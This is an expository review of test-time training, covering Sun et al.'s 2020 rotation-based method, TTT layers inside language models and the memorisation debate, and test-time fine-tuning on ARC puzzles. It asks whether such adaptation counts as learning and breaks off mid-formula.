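# Test-time training from Sun et al. (2020) to ARC: does adapting at inference count as learning?

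## The 2020 proposal and four senses of "learning"

Test-time training (TTT) is a family of machine-learning methods that update a model's weights on the case it is about to answer. Usually, engineers train a model on a large body of data, freeze it, and then run it on new inputs. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2020) proposed TTT in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* for photographs that differ from the training data. It later became a building block for language models and, from 2023, a main method for solving a set of puzzles called ARC.

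Researchers in the field routinely call this kind of adaptation learning, but the word has several meanings in computer science, and a method can meet one without meeting another. A network that adjusts itself to one photograph, identifies the object in it and then returns to its earlier state has certainly changed, but it is less clear whether it has learned.

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of grid puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle gives a few demonstration pairs, which are solved examples with an input grid and an output grid. The solver must infer the rule from these pairs and apply it to a new input. *PotARCin* (2026) notes that AI systems have nearly saturated the original set. Two successors, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, have followed.

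### Training on one unlabelled image

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using its weights, adjustable numbers that often run into the millions. Training needs a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are wrong. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises or falls as that weight changes. A gradient step shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets how far.

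Ordinary supervised training also needs labels, such as the word "ship" attached to a photograph. A self-supervised task gets its labels from the input. For example, if a program rotates a photograph by 90 degrees, the angle is the label, and nobody has to write it down.

Sun and colleagues wanted to solve the problem of distribution shift, a systematic difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. The cause might be fog, a noisy sensor, or something no one can identify. Researchers usually try to anticipate the shift during training. Sun and colleagues observed that even an unlabeled test image gives a hint about the distribution it came from, and they let the model's weights depend on that hint.

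Their network is shaped like a Y. The stem is a shared feature extractor, made up of the lower layers that turn pixels into features. Above it, the network splits into two branches. One performs the main task of classifying the object, and the other predicts whether the image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Before deployment, both branches train jointly on the same images, with the two losses added together, so the stem comes to produce features that serve both tasks.

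1. The program makes a batch of copies of the image by random cropping and mirroring, and rotates them.
2. It takes a gradient step on the rotation loss, which changes the weights of the stem. The branch that names objects stays as it was.
3. It repeats this with fresh copies, for ten steps in all.
4. The network names the object, using the altered stem and the old main branch.
5. The program throws the altered weights away and goes back to the original model for the next image. This is the reset.

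No step uses the true label of the test image. The learning rate is 0.001, the same as at the end of ordinary training, so the changes are small.

The paper also describes an online version, which keeps the updated weights from one image to the next instead of resetting them, and takes one gradient step per image instead of ten. Sun and colleagues recommend it when images arrive in a stream from the same distribution, or from one that changes gradually. Both versions are slower than ordinary prediction, which needs only a single forward pass through the network.

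### What the experiments found

The comparisons involve three systems: a plain network trained only to recognise objects, a jointly trained network whose weights stay fixed at test time, and the jointly trained network with TTT. Joint training alone makes a network more robust, so only the gap between the second and third systems measures what the test-time update contributes.

One benchmark was CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 small photographs whose makers had followed the procedure behind the older, widely used CIFAR-10 test set as closely as they could. People do equally well on both sets and notice no difference between them, yet networks make about twice as many errors on the newer one. The plain network got 17.4% of CIFAR-10.1 wrong, the fixed jointly trained network 16.7%, and TTT 15.9%. Nearly half of the total improvement therefore came from joint training, before any test images were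 used. The other 0.8 points amount to 16 photographs. Sun and colleagues acknowledged that this was small compared with the drop in performance they were trying to repair, but it was notable in 2020 because no earlier method had improved an existing model on this set.

TTT had larger effects on artificially corrupted images. The CIFAR-10-C benchmark applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and pixelation, at five levels of severity. Standard TTT beat the fixed, jointly trained network every time. The online version often beat it by more than 10% and was never more than 0.2% worse.

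Sun and colleagues then compared online TTT with an unsupervised domain adaptation method that trained with access to the entire unlabeled test set. Online TTT could use only the current test image and those before it, but it had lower error on 13 of the 15 corruptions, losing on impulse noise and contrast. Their explanation is that the other method has to find features that suit both the training and test images, whereas online TTT's features no longer have to suit the training images.

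A further experiment used corrupted copies of ImageNet, a far larger collection. The online version's accuracy had risen markedly after 10,000 images and was still rising near the end of the 50,000. On uncorrupted images it showed no visible trend. Sun et al. wrote that the rising curves looked "as if we were training on the test set", though the program was never given the labels.

On video frames, test-time training raised accuracy from 15.5% to 21.6% for dogs and from 66.7% to 77.8% for ships, compared with the fixed jointly trained network, but accuracy for airplanes stayed at 70.2%. Many of the airplane frames had black margins on two sides, which reveal the rotation angle without the network having to look at the object. Others showed a plane against open sky, where even a person often cannot tell which way up the picture should be. Predicting the rotation was therefore either too easy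 or impossible, and training on it taught the network nothing useful about airplanes.

### When practice on one task helps another

The airplane result points to the weak joint in the method: why should getting better at guessing angles make a network better at naming objects? Sun and colleagues answered with a theorem. Write $l_m$ for the loss on the main task, $l_s$ for the loss on the self-supervised task and $\theta$ for the weights. For a test image $x$ with true label $y$,

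$$\langle \nabla l_m(x,y;\theta),\, \nabla l_s(x;\theta)\rangle > \epsilon \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; l_m\big(x,y;\,\theta-\eta\nabla l_s(x;\theta)\big) < l_m(x,y;\theta).$$

The left side requires the two gradients to point broadly the same way, by a margin $\epsilon$ greater than zero. If they do, a step that reduces the rotation loss also reduces the loss on the main task, recognition. The result holds for a suitably small learning rate, $\eta = \epsilon/\beta G^2$, where $G$ limits the size of both gradients and $\beta$ limits how quickly the gradient of the main loss can change. It also assumes that the main loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

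In a small linear network, the condition requires both branches to err in the same direction on the image and to use the shared features in similar ways. If only one of these holds, the update makes recognition worse.

The theorem does not cover deep networks, which are not convex, so Sun and colleagues tested the relationship empirically. Across 75 test sets (15 corruptions at each of five levels), they compared the average agreement between the gradients with the improvement from TTT. The correlation was 0.93 for the standard version and 0.89 for the online one. This is strong evidence about which kinds of corruptions TTT can help with. It is less useful for deciding whether to use TTT on a given image, because computing the gradient of the main loss requires the true label.

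Gandelsman, Sun and colleagues (2022) called this theory "intuitive but shallow" in *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders*, because it replaces one unknown, the test distribution, with another, a self-supervised task whose gradients happen to agree with the main task's. They swapped rotation prediction for a more general task, reconstructing images with 75% of their patches hidden. Accuracy rose on all 15 ImageNet corruptions at the highest severity, by 0.8 to 19.1 points over a fixed model. They also proved that, in a simple linear case, some amount of test-time training does better on average than none. A fixed model is biased towards its training data and a model built from one image is erratic, but a mixture of the two improves on the fixed model.

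### What the authors take themselves to be doing

From the start, Sun and his co-authors had aims beyond robustness to conditions such as fog. They end the 2020 paper with the hope that researchers will abandon "the artificial division between training and testing altogether" and that much of a model's learning will one day happen after deployment.

In continual learning, the branch of machine learning that trains one model on a sequence of tasks, the central problem is that the model forgets earlier tasks. Sun and colleagues, however, saw little to worry about in forgetting, because the network has already given its answer on past test images and can train on one again if it comes back. Their comparison with domain adaptation even led them to suggest that forgetting might be an advantage.

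The comparison with people came later. In *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) brought TTT inside language models, as a network layer whose memory is itself a small model in training. Under the closing question "Why do we study TTT?", they write that some of them regard AI as a way to probe human intelligence. Standard machine learning trains on a shuffled set of independent examples and then tests on a separate set, whereas a person meets one long, connected sequence of events, any piece of which can serve as practice and as test.

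Tandon, Dalal and colleagues turned this into a definition in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (December 2025), on which Sun was the project lead. For them, test-time training is any training that sets up a potentially different learning problem for each test case. Their example is the commute to work, which is a test because the commuter wants to arrive this morning, and also training because the experience will help on later mornings.

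They sort the methods that fit the definition into three forms:

- *Training on nearest neighbours.* The program looks up the training examples most similar to the test case and trains on those before it predicts. A simple model can then behave like a much larger one, since it has to be right only in one small region at a time.
- *Training for novel instances.* When the training set holds nothing similar enough, the program makes new training data out of the test case. The rotated photographs of 2020 belong here. So do the methods for ARC, and AlphaProof, a mathematics system that generated easier versions of each competition problem and practised on them.
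- *Training on sequences.* The test case is a stretch of video or text, and the weights carry forward what came earlier in it. The aim is a longer memory.

For neighbours and novel instances, the model resets after each prediction. Tandon and colleagues say this differs from the human learning they take as their example, since "humans do not constantly reset their minds", and what a person remembers of the last problem often helps with the next. They cite a robot that adapted to the video stream of its own workstation and improved much more without resets.

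The commute analogy supports only part of the family. It suits the online version of the 2020 method but fits the standard version badly. A commuter who forgot each morning's experience on reaching the office might still arrive on time, but the journey would be no use as training for the next day.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the ideas behind test-time training (TTT) predate 2020. Vladimir Vapnik's principle of transduction, from statistical learning theory, is to solve only the particular case at hand and not the broader problem behind it. In practice, methods built on it usually needed many test cases at once, whereas TTT can work with one. Local learning, which Léon Bottou and Vapnik described in 1992, trains on the neighbours of each test input, and a similar procedure existed in statistics in the 1970s. Dynamic evaluation continues to train a language model on the text it is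 processing. Fast-weight methods, which go back to the 1980s, update part of a network quickly on the most relevant data while the rest changes slowly. In the 2024 paper, Sun and colleagues regard TTT as a special case of fast weights, distinguished by an explicit learning problem with the test case as its target.

### Four senses of learning

The least demanding sense is *learning as updating*, in which a procedure fits weights to data by reducing a loss. This is close to how Tandon and colleagues describe training, as formulating a learning problem and then solving it. This sense excludes in-context learning, in which a language model adapts to examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same. Both versions of the 2020 method clearly meet it, since they consist of gradient steps on a loss. But updating guarantees very little, since the network also took its ten steps on the airplanes.

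*Learning as improvement* defines learning by its result. The standard source is Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook *Machine Learning*, and KDnuggets' *A Concise Explanation of Learning Algorithms with the Mitchell Paradigm* (2018) reproduces its definition. A program learns from experience if its measured performance on a class of tasks improves with more of that experience. Mitchell's wording allows a program to be scored on the examples it has just practised, so a useful version must also require improvement on cases the system did not train on.

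With that addition, it is harder to say whether the standard version of TTT counts as learning. It trains on the test image but never sees the answer, so memorised answers cannot explain the lower error on CIFAR-10.1. But it uses the altered weights only on the image that produced them. Gandelsman and colleagues write that the model needs only to "overfit" to its single training sample, because that sample is also the test. If a "case" means an image, the standard version fails. If it means a question with an answer to get right, the standard version passes, though by a modest margin. The second reading seems better, since the benchmark scores answers. The online version passes on either reading, because its accuracy on corrupted images rose as the stream went on, which means that training on earlier images helped with later ones.

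*Learning as retention* requires that what a system gains persist and help with later tasks. Herbert Simon's 1983 definition, quoted in the university course notes *Intro to Machine Learning*, requires that the changes let the system do the same task, or others from the same population, "more effectively the next time". The standard version of test-time training does not meet this condition, because it deliberately resets after each image and keeps nothing from it. The online version does retain something, but it depends on the next image coming from roughly the same distribution as the last, much as Simon's definition limits later tasks to the same population. It keeps a fit to present conditions rather than building up a store of skills, and Sun et al. were content to let the older fit fade.

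The last sense is *learning as efficient skill acquisition*, which comes from Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, though Chollet was defining intelligence rather than learning. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC competitions, quotes the definition as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", relative to a system's priors (its built-in knowledge), its experience, and how hard the generalisation is. These qualifications matter because enough data or built-in knowledge can produce skill at a fixed task, so a high score alone is weak evidence of the system's own power to generalise. In ARC, the demonstration pairs are the experience and the rule is the skill. *PotARCin* clarifies that the acquisition takes place within a single puzzle and that the term does not refer to continual learning. A system could therefore do well by Chollet's standard without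 retention, forgetting each rule as soon as it had used it.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of artificial general intelligence, warns that the standard is tied so closely to one type of abstraction puzzle that it may measure aptitude for such puzzles.

The 2020 method acquires no new skill, although it looks efficient because it adapts to a single unlabelled image, about as little experience as a system could have. The network had already learned to tell a ship from a dog from 50,000 labelled photographs, and the test-time update recovers some of that ability under worse conditions. The designers chose the exercise that makes the recovery possible, rotation, and it worked only where that exercise suited the object. An ARC puzzle is a different kind of test because its demonstration pairs come with answers and the rule behind them may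 be new to the model.

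## Weight updates inside a language model: mathematical analysis and tests

Sun et al. (2020) chose the self-supervised task for their method by hand. For the 2024 language-model layer, Sun and colleagues used ordinary training to learn the task instead.

### A hidden state that is itself a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it, so it needs some record of the earlier tokens. Most current models are transformers, which use self-attention. For every token, they store a key (a vector that works like an address) and a value (the content stored under it). Each new token produces a query, which the layer compares with all the stored keys. This record is nearly lossless, but it grows with the text, and so does the computation needed for each new token. Recurrent networks compress the past into a hidden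 state of fixed size, which keeps the computation per token constant but loses detail.

Sun and colleagues started from the observation that ordinary training already compresses enormous amounts of text into a model's weights. They made the hidden state a small model $f$ with weights $W$, and they made each update of the state a training step:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell(W_{t-1};x_t), \qquad \ell(W;x_t)=\big\|f(\theta_K x_t;W)-\theta_V x_t\big\|^2 .$$

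Here $x_t$ is the vector for the current token and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The matrix $\theta_K$ turns the token into a key and $\theta_V$ turns it into a value. The exercise is to predict the value from the key, which later authors call key-value binding. A third matrix, $\theta_Q$, produces the query, and the layer's output is $f(\theta_Q x_t;W_t)$.

The inner loop updates $W$ as the model reads one text. The outer loop is ordinary training on many texts. It reduces next-token prediction error by adjusting everything else, including the three matrices, the learning rate and the starting weights $W_0$. To do so, it differentiates through the inner updates, which means taking gradients of gradients. The outer loop thus selects the inner loop's training task from a large family, according to how well training on that task helps the network predict text.

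Once the model is in use, only the inner loop runs. *Universal Test-Time Training* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same arrangement in a later design. The outer parameters stay fixed, and $W$ returns to its learned starting point between sequences, so the layer carries nothing it gains from one text into the next.

Perplexity, the usual score for a language model, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model's prediction leaves open, so lower is better. On texts of 32,000 tokens, the perplexity of the TTT layers kept falling with more context, as a transformer's did. Mamba, a widely used recurrent network, stopped improving after about 16,000 tokens.

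### Attention as a special case

Sun and colleagues also proved two equivalences that complicate any claim about learning. The first concerns linear attention, a cheaper form of attention that leaves out the softmax, the step that turns similarity scores into proportions. Take a linear inner model $f(x)=Wx$ with $W_0=0$ and $\eta=1/2$, and compute every gradient at $W_0$ instead of at the current weights. This is batch gradient descent. A model with zero weights predicts zero, so the step for each token simply adds the product of its value and its key to $W$. The output for a query $q$ is then

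$$z_t=\sum_{s\le t} v_s\,(k_s\cdot q),$$

which is the definition of linear attention.

Suppose the layer reads the key $(1,0)$ with the value 2, then the key $(0.6,0.8)$ with the value 3. The batch rule adds $2\cdot(1,0)$ and $3\cdot(0.6,0.8)$, which gives $W=(3.8,\,2.4)$. Applying $W$ to the second key gives $3.8\times0.6+2.4\times0.8=4.2$ instead of 3. The result is too high because the two keys overlap, which adds part of the first value to the second.

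The online rule computes each gradient at the current weights. After the first pair, $W=(2,0)$, which already predicts 1.2 for the second key. The error is 1.8, so the rule adds only $1.8\cdot(0.6,0.8)$, which gives $W=(3.08,\,1.44)$. The prediction for the second key is now exactly 3.0, but the prediction for the first key has risen from the correct value of 2 to 3.08.

The other theorem replaces the trained weights with a kernel estimator. This statistical method keeps all its data and predicts a weighted average of the known values, giving more weight to similar cases. With an exponential measure of similarity, the estimator is exactly self-attention. In the example, it returns about 2.6 for the second key, a weighted average of 2 and 3.

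If updates of this kind count as learning, ordinary attention may count too. Linear attention computes the same function as a TTT layer taking batch steps. Learning as updating cannot separate the two, because whether the function "fits weights by reducing a loss" depends on which of two equivalent formulas we use. Self-attention fits no weights, so it doesn't meet that definition, but it is a form of kernel estimator, which is a standard learner in statistics. Self-attention also fits the definition of learning as improvement well, since transformers predict later tokens better after reading earlier ones.

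Sun and colleagues measured how much a TTT layer gains by departing from linear attention, using models with 125 million parameters. The layer that is mathematically equal to linear attention scored a perplexity of 15.23, the same as their implementation of linear attention. Adding normalisation and a shortcut connection to the inner model, along with a learned starting point, lowered perplexity to 14.05. Switching from one batch covering the whole 2,048-token sequence to mini-batches of 16 tokens lowered it by another 1.70 to 12.35, the largest gain from any single change. With mini-batches, each gradient starts from weights that all the earlier batches have altered. Building each step on the previous ones clearly helps, though the experiment does not isolate error correction as the reason.

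### The case against memorisation

The common explanation of these layers is that the inner loop stores key-value pairs in $W$ and the query retrieves them. In February 2026, Liu, Elflein and colleagues, a team led by NVIDIA researchers, challenged this explanation in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They examined two published designs, LaCT and ViTTT. LaCT updates its inner weights in large chunks, and they tested it on language and on view synthesis, the task of rendering a scene from a new camera position. ViTTT classifies images.

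The first test increased the number of inner gradient steps at inference. The inner loss fell, so the layer fit values to keys more closely, but results on both language and view synthesis got steadily worse.

The researchers then replaced gradient descent in the inner loop with gradient ascent, which moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss and should ruin a memory. They retrained each model from scratch with ascent so that the surrounding network could adapt, and the models performed about as well as before. Using the key in place of the query also changed performance little.

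| Version | Language (perplexity, lower is better) | View synthesis (PSNR in dB, higher is better) | Image classification (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Key in place of query | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |
| Reduced to linear attention | 16.80 | 25.73 | 79.54% |

They also found that queries and keys in a trained view-synthesis model occupy visibly different regions of the vector space. The inner model is trained on keys but then applied to queries, which differ from them, so it is poorly suited to retrieval.

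Their alternative explanation is algebraic. Suppose the inner model ends in a linear layer without a bias term, so that $f(x)=\phi(x)W$, where $\phi$ stands for all the earlier layers. After a series of gradient steps, the output for a query is

$$o_t=\phi_{t+1}(q_t)\Big(W_0+\sum_{i\le t}\phi_i(k_i)^{\top} g_i\Big), \qquad g_i=-\eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f_i(k_i)} .$$

This has the form of linear attention, with $\phi_i(k_i)$ as the effective key and $g_i$ as the effective value. The result also holds for gradient descent with momentum. Liu and colleagues conclude that the inner loop mixes features of queries, keys and values in a way that depends on the text so far, and that it neither memorises nor performs "meta learning" in the conventional sense.

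The theory also had practical value. Many refinements designers had added to improve the supposed memory were unnecessary. Updating only the last layer of the inner model gave the best language score, 15.93, and some simplified versions can process a text in parallel, which made the test-time training layer up to four times faster at inference.

Liu and colleagues analyze only key-value binding with a linear, bias-free final layer. They explicitly exclude methods whose inner loop trains on the final task.

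### Does the conclusion follow?

Rewriting an update rule as linear attention does not show that the process isn't learning. The online rule in the worked example can be written this way, with effective values of 2 and 1.8, so the answer for the second key is $2\times0.6+1.8\times1=3.0$. The 1.8 is a prediction error, which the layer can compute only by running the model with the weights from the first update, so the rule still corrects errors when written as linear attention. The same algebra applies to the last layer of any network trained by gradient descent, because its final weights are the starting weights plus a sum of products of effective values and inputs, yet ordinary training still counts as learning. Linear attention doesn't rule out memory either, since its state is a sum of stored key-value products.

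The experiment with extra steps is weak evidence too. Liu and colleagues added the steps only at inference, to networks that the outer loop had trained for the original number, and they attribute the decline to this mismatch. Replacing queries with keys shows that a separate query is unnecessary, but a memory can work well when it is read by key, as in the worked example.

*Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (Hu, October 2026) greatly weakens the evidence from gradient ascent. That evidence looks much stronger at first, because it is hard to believe that a system stores information if it works equally well when trained to store it badly. But LaCT and ViTTT use the negative dot product $-\langle v, f(k)\rangle$ as their loss, which falls as the output grows in the direction of the value. Unlike squared error, this loss contains no prediction error. With a linear inner model and a learning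 rate of 1, descent on the two pairs in the example produces $(3.8,\,2.4)$, and ascent produces $(-3.8,\,-2.4)$. The ascent model answers $-4.2$ where the descent model answers $4.2$. Both have stored the same information, and any later layer can undo the difference by flipping a sign.

Hu proves more generally that, under stated conditions, every network trained with ascent has a counterpart trained with descent that gives identical outputs. Liu and colleagues had also noted that the outer loop compensates for the change of sign, but they took the ascent result as evidence that the layer does not act as a memory. If the two versions are equivalent, though, we should expect equal scores even if the layer does store information. The ascent result does count against the narrower claim that the layer works because it lowers the specific loss its designers chose.

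Squared error has no such symmetry, so the direction of the update matters. Hu trained a small classifier from scratch with a plain squared-error loss, using each sign. Descent reached 79.5% accuracy and ascent reached 70.4%. This was a toy task in a single configuration, so the result is weak evidence of how a large language model would fare.

### Measuring what the updates carry

Hu also tested trained TTT-Linear models on about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*. Freezing the inner weights raised the perplexity of the 760-million-parameter model from 12.77 to 54.18. TTT layers replace attention in these models, so freezing them removes most of the network's access to earlier text. The increase shows how heavily this network depends on its updates. A network trained without them from the start would have learned to compensate.

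Hu then removed only the part of each update that comes from the model's own prediction, and perplexity rose by just under 3%. Explicitly subtracting what the model already predicts made the online rule right in the worked example, but it seems to contribute only modestly here. The rest of the update still depends on the current weights through the normalisation step, so Hu does not claim that all error correction has gone.

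*Modular TTT* (Tang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) trained many variants under matched conditions and reached a compatible result. At 160 million parameters, squared error gave a loss of 3.0380 and the dot product gave 3.0383. Deeper inner models did worse than a single linear layer, which supports Liu and colleagues' doubts about elaborate memories. Gradual forgetting, which shrinks the contribution of older tokens at each step, lowered the squared-error variant's loss substantially, from 3.2005 to 3.0380.

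*Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) tests recall directly, unlike the scores above, by hiding a pass-key in a long stretch of irrelevant text. Its models have 1.3 billion parameters and combine a key-value layer with attention to the latest 512 tokens. At 16,000 tokens, attention alone found the pass-key 2.8% of the time. Adding a key-value layer with a new update rule raised this to 93.6%, although training had used texts of only about 2,000 tokens. LaCT, one of the designs that Liu and colleagues studied, found the pass-key every time at 2,000 tokens, compared with 26.8% for attention alone, but only 3.0% of the time at 16,000.

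These layers can store a specific string in their weights and reproduce it. Perplexity is a poor guide to this ability, as another comparison in the same paper shows. When the researchers averaged the momentum and forgetting rates over each chunk of text, recall at 2,000 tokens fell from 95.6% to 25.2%, while language-modelling scores stayed level or improved slightly. Liu and colleagues reported only perplexity for language when they compared ascent with descent, so their experiment could have missed a large gain or loss in memory.

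### Training on the next token itself

This dispute does not apply to an earlier method, the end-to-end version of test-time training that Tandon and colleagues published in December 2025, because that method does not bind keys to values. Its inner loop trains on the task the model will be scored on. The model reads a block of 1,000 tokens, measures how well it predicted each one, and takes a gradient step on that loss before reading the next block. These steps update ordinary layers in the last quarter of the network. A second, fixed layer beside each updated one preserves what the model learned in training, and the model uses attention for the latest 8,000 tokens.

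The outer loop trains the starting weights to give a low loss after they are updated. In a toy experiment, Tandon and colleagues removed all attention from a small transformer, so that it received only the current token and could use earlier tokens only through changes to its weights. Updating a conventionally trained version of this network, the method used in older work on dynamic evaluation, barely improved it. When the outer loop had trained the starting weights, the same kind of update made the network perform almost as well as one with full attention, and its loss fell as the text went on.

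This gain is good evidence of learning as improvement. The model predicts every token before it trains on it, so memorised answers cannot explain the gain. The result also shows that the ability to learn from a text comes largely from the outer loop. On Chollet's measure, that preparation would have to count as part of what the system already had before the task.

In a full model of 760 million parameters, the loss was 2.805 with updates and 2.825 for the same architecture trained without them. This difference of 0.020, or about 2% in perplexity, is small but well above the 0.001 that Tandon and colleagues treat as noise. Key-value binding reached 2.818. Some of the improvement with updates may not come from their content. In larger models, the end-to-end method was already ahead of full attention in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update. Tandon and colleagues suggest that its starting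 weights need to suit only the present block, because later updates will adapt them to later text, whereas fixed weights must suit everything that might follow.

Tests on long texts give clearer evidence that the updates carry information. In 3-billion-parameter models given texts of 128,000 tokens, attention to only the latest 8,000 tokens performed worst of the methods compared. Adding the updates made it perform best, better even than full attention, and it processed the text 2.7 times faster. The amount of storage also mattered. In the 760-million-parameter model, updating six of the 24 layers was enough to keep pace with full attention as texts grew longer, but updating one or three was not.

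The end-to-end model did poorly on exact recall, however. At 128,000 tokens it scored 0.06 on pass-key retrieval, against 0.99 for full attention and 0.07 for the short attention window alone, so its updates had preserved essentially nothing of the pass-key. Tandon and colleagues expected this, because their method compresses a text and drops details that seem irrelevant. They complain that key-value binding has led many people to see test-time training as memorisation when its purpose is generalisation. A key-value layer scored only 0.01 in their test, so the high recall in *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* depends on the update rule and the length of the text.

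Later work has tried to make the stored information more useful for prediction. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) replaces the learned target of each update with the model's own internal state after it has seen the next token. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) keeps the inner loop but adds questions about the earlier text to the outer loop during training, so that the fixed parameters learn to build a memory that can answer them. Both keep the division between the loops. Within a single text, the weights can retain enough to improve predictions thousands of tokens later, which meets the standard of learning as retention if later passages count as "later tasks". The retained information does not carry over to the next text, which starts again from the same $W_0$.

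## Controlled experiments on ARC: where the gain comes from

An ARC puzzle comes with solved examples, typically two to seven, so a model can be trained at test time on examples of the same rule it must apply. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) did this with language models in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning* and measured what each part of the procedure added.

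### One puzzle, step by step

Before any test puzzle arrives, the researchers train a Llama language model on synthetic ARC-style puzzles. Some come from programs that generate new examples of ARC's 400 public training puzzles, and others from 6,426 puzzle generators that GPT-4 models wrote. The model receives each grid as rows of digits, one digit per colour.

Suppose a test puzzle has three demonstration pairs, A, B and C, and one test input.

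1. *Leave-one-out exercises.* The program hides the output of one pair and uses the other two as examples. This gives three exercises: predict C from A and B, B from A and C, and A from B and C. The program also adds copies with the examples in a different order.
2. *Augmentation.* It rotates, mirrors, recolours, shifts or enlarges the grids, making the same change throughout an exercise. This produces up to 250 exercises.
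3. *A separate weight update.* The program trains on the exercises in two passes. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Each puzzle gets its own set.
4. *Voting.* The adapted model answers rotated and mirrored copies of the test puzzle. The program turns the answers back to the original orientation and keeps the two most popular, since ARC allows two guesses.
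5. *Reset.* The program removes the added weights before the next puzzle.

Write $x_A$ and $y_A$ for the input and output of pair A, and so on. For the exercise that hides C, the loss is

$$L(\theta)=\ell(y_B\mid x_A,y_A,x_B;\theta)+\ell(y_C\mid x_A,y_A,x_B,y_B,x_C;\theta),$$

where $\ell$ is high when the model gives the correct grid a low probability. The $y_B$ term makes the model attempt the rule after a single example.

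Training on the single case and then resetting the model both come from the 2020 method, but the use of labels is new. Because the exercise and the test share a rule, the mismatch that made rotation prediction fail on the airplanes is much less likely. The model also trains on A, B and C and then answers a different grid, so a correct answer is success on a case the weights were not fitted to. That was debatable for the 2020 version. A footnote in the paper describes the use of the term "test-time training" for layers inside a language model as "related but distinct".

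### What each part adds

Akyürek and colleagues tested their test-time training method on 80 ARC puzzles of mixed difficulty, changing one component at a time in a model with one billion parameters.

| Version | Puzzles solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| No test-time training | about 5 |
| Full method | 29 |
| No loss on the demonstration outputs | 26 |
| One shared update for all puzzles | 22 |
| Plain input-output pairs instead of leave-one-out exercises | 18 |
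| No augmentation | 13 |

Augmentation matters most. When the model trains on plain input-output pairs, the prompt contains no examples, so the weights have to store the whole rule. The model still solves more than three times as many puzzles as it does without training. It solves even more when the training exercises have the same form as the test, with examples in the prompt. Much of the benefit of updating the weights is therefore that the model gets better at in-context learning.

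With the shared update, the gain is 17 puzzles instead of 24. Some of that gain may come from practice on the evaluation puzzles as a group, but the result does not prove that the gain is generic, because the shared update also trained on every puzzle's own pairs. The researchers chose settings such as the learning rate on these same 80 puzzles, which may inflate the results slightly.

On all 400 public evaluation puzzles, combining the update and the vote raised an eight-billion-parameter model's score from 18.3% to 47.1%. Adding a stronger starting model and a system that writes programs raised the score to 61.9%, close to the human average of 60.2%. The combined system scored 47.5% on a hidden set of puzzles. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the hidden puzzles differ more from the training data, and they acknowledge that Llama's original training may have included the public ones.

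### A test without rotations or voting

The ICML version of Akyürek, Damani and colleagues' paper, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2025), added an experiment on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 reasoning tasks, mostly in ordinary language. Geometric changes such as rotation don't apply to text, so the researchers used no geometric augmentation and no vote. They also skipped the preparatory training on similar tasks. For each task, the model trained on ten solved examples and then answered new questions, usually 240 of them.

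Average accuracy rose from 50.5% with the examples only in the prompt to 57.8%. The gain is smaller than on ARC but in some ways better evidence of learning as improvement, because a single update had to help with many new questions. The update also lasted for all of them, which is retention within one task. Training on plain pairs reached only 51.5%, so on these tasks the weights gained little that worked without examples in the prompt.

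The gain varied widely across tasks. Twelve improved by at least two percentage points, and two got worse by at least that much. Accuracy on Boolean Expressions, which asks for the value of a logical formula, fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. Akyürek and colleagues suspect that the updates help with patterns, such as matching brackets or ordering adjectives, and not with step-by-step calculation. That doesn't clearly explain why choosing similar films was also among the four tasks that gained most, and they leave the question open.

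A shared update helped here, although it hurt on ARC. The researchers attribute this to the plain-language instructions, which keep the tasks apart, whereas ARC puzzles look alike and pull the shared weights in conflicting directions. If they are right, the reset that ARC methods rely on partly compensates for the model's inability to tell its tasks apart.

### Starting from random weights

A language model has had so much earlier training that it is hard to tell what a puzzle's three examples contributed. Their contribution is easier to measure in smaller networks.

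Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, treated each puzzle as a task of turning one picture into another. Their network, Vision ARC (VARC), has 18 million parameters. It places a grid on a larger canvas, cuts the canvas into small patches and predicts the colour of every position in the output. It never reads the demonstration pairs as a prompt, so all its information about the rule must be in its weights, including a task token, a vector of 512 numbers that is trained afresh for each puzzle.

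VARC solved 54.5% of the ARC evaluation puzzles after training on the 400 training puzzles and about 400,000 generated examples of them. Without any earlier training, it solved 26.4%. With the same trained weights, a majority vote over 510 views of the grid raised the one-guess score to 49.8%, from 35.9% with a single view. Training separately on each test puzzle beat training on all of them together by about ten points, and Hu and colleagues suspect that the joint version forgot some of what it had learned earlier.

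In October 2026, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, compared VARC with TRM, a seven-million-parameter network that runs its answer through the same layers many times and refines it on each pass. Earlier results for the two were hard to compare because their designers had used different amounts of training. The study defines the budget as

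$$B = D\times V\times P,$$

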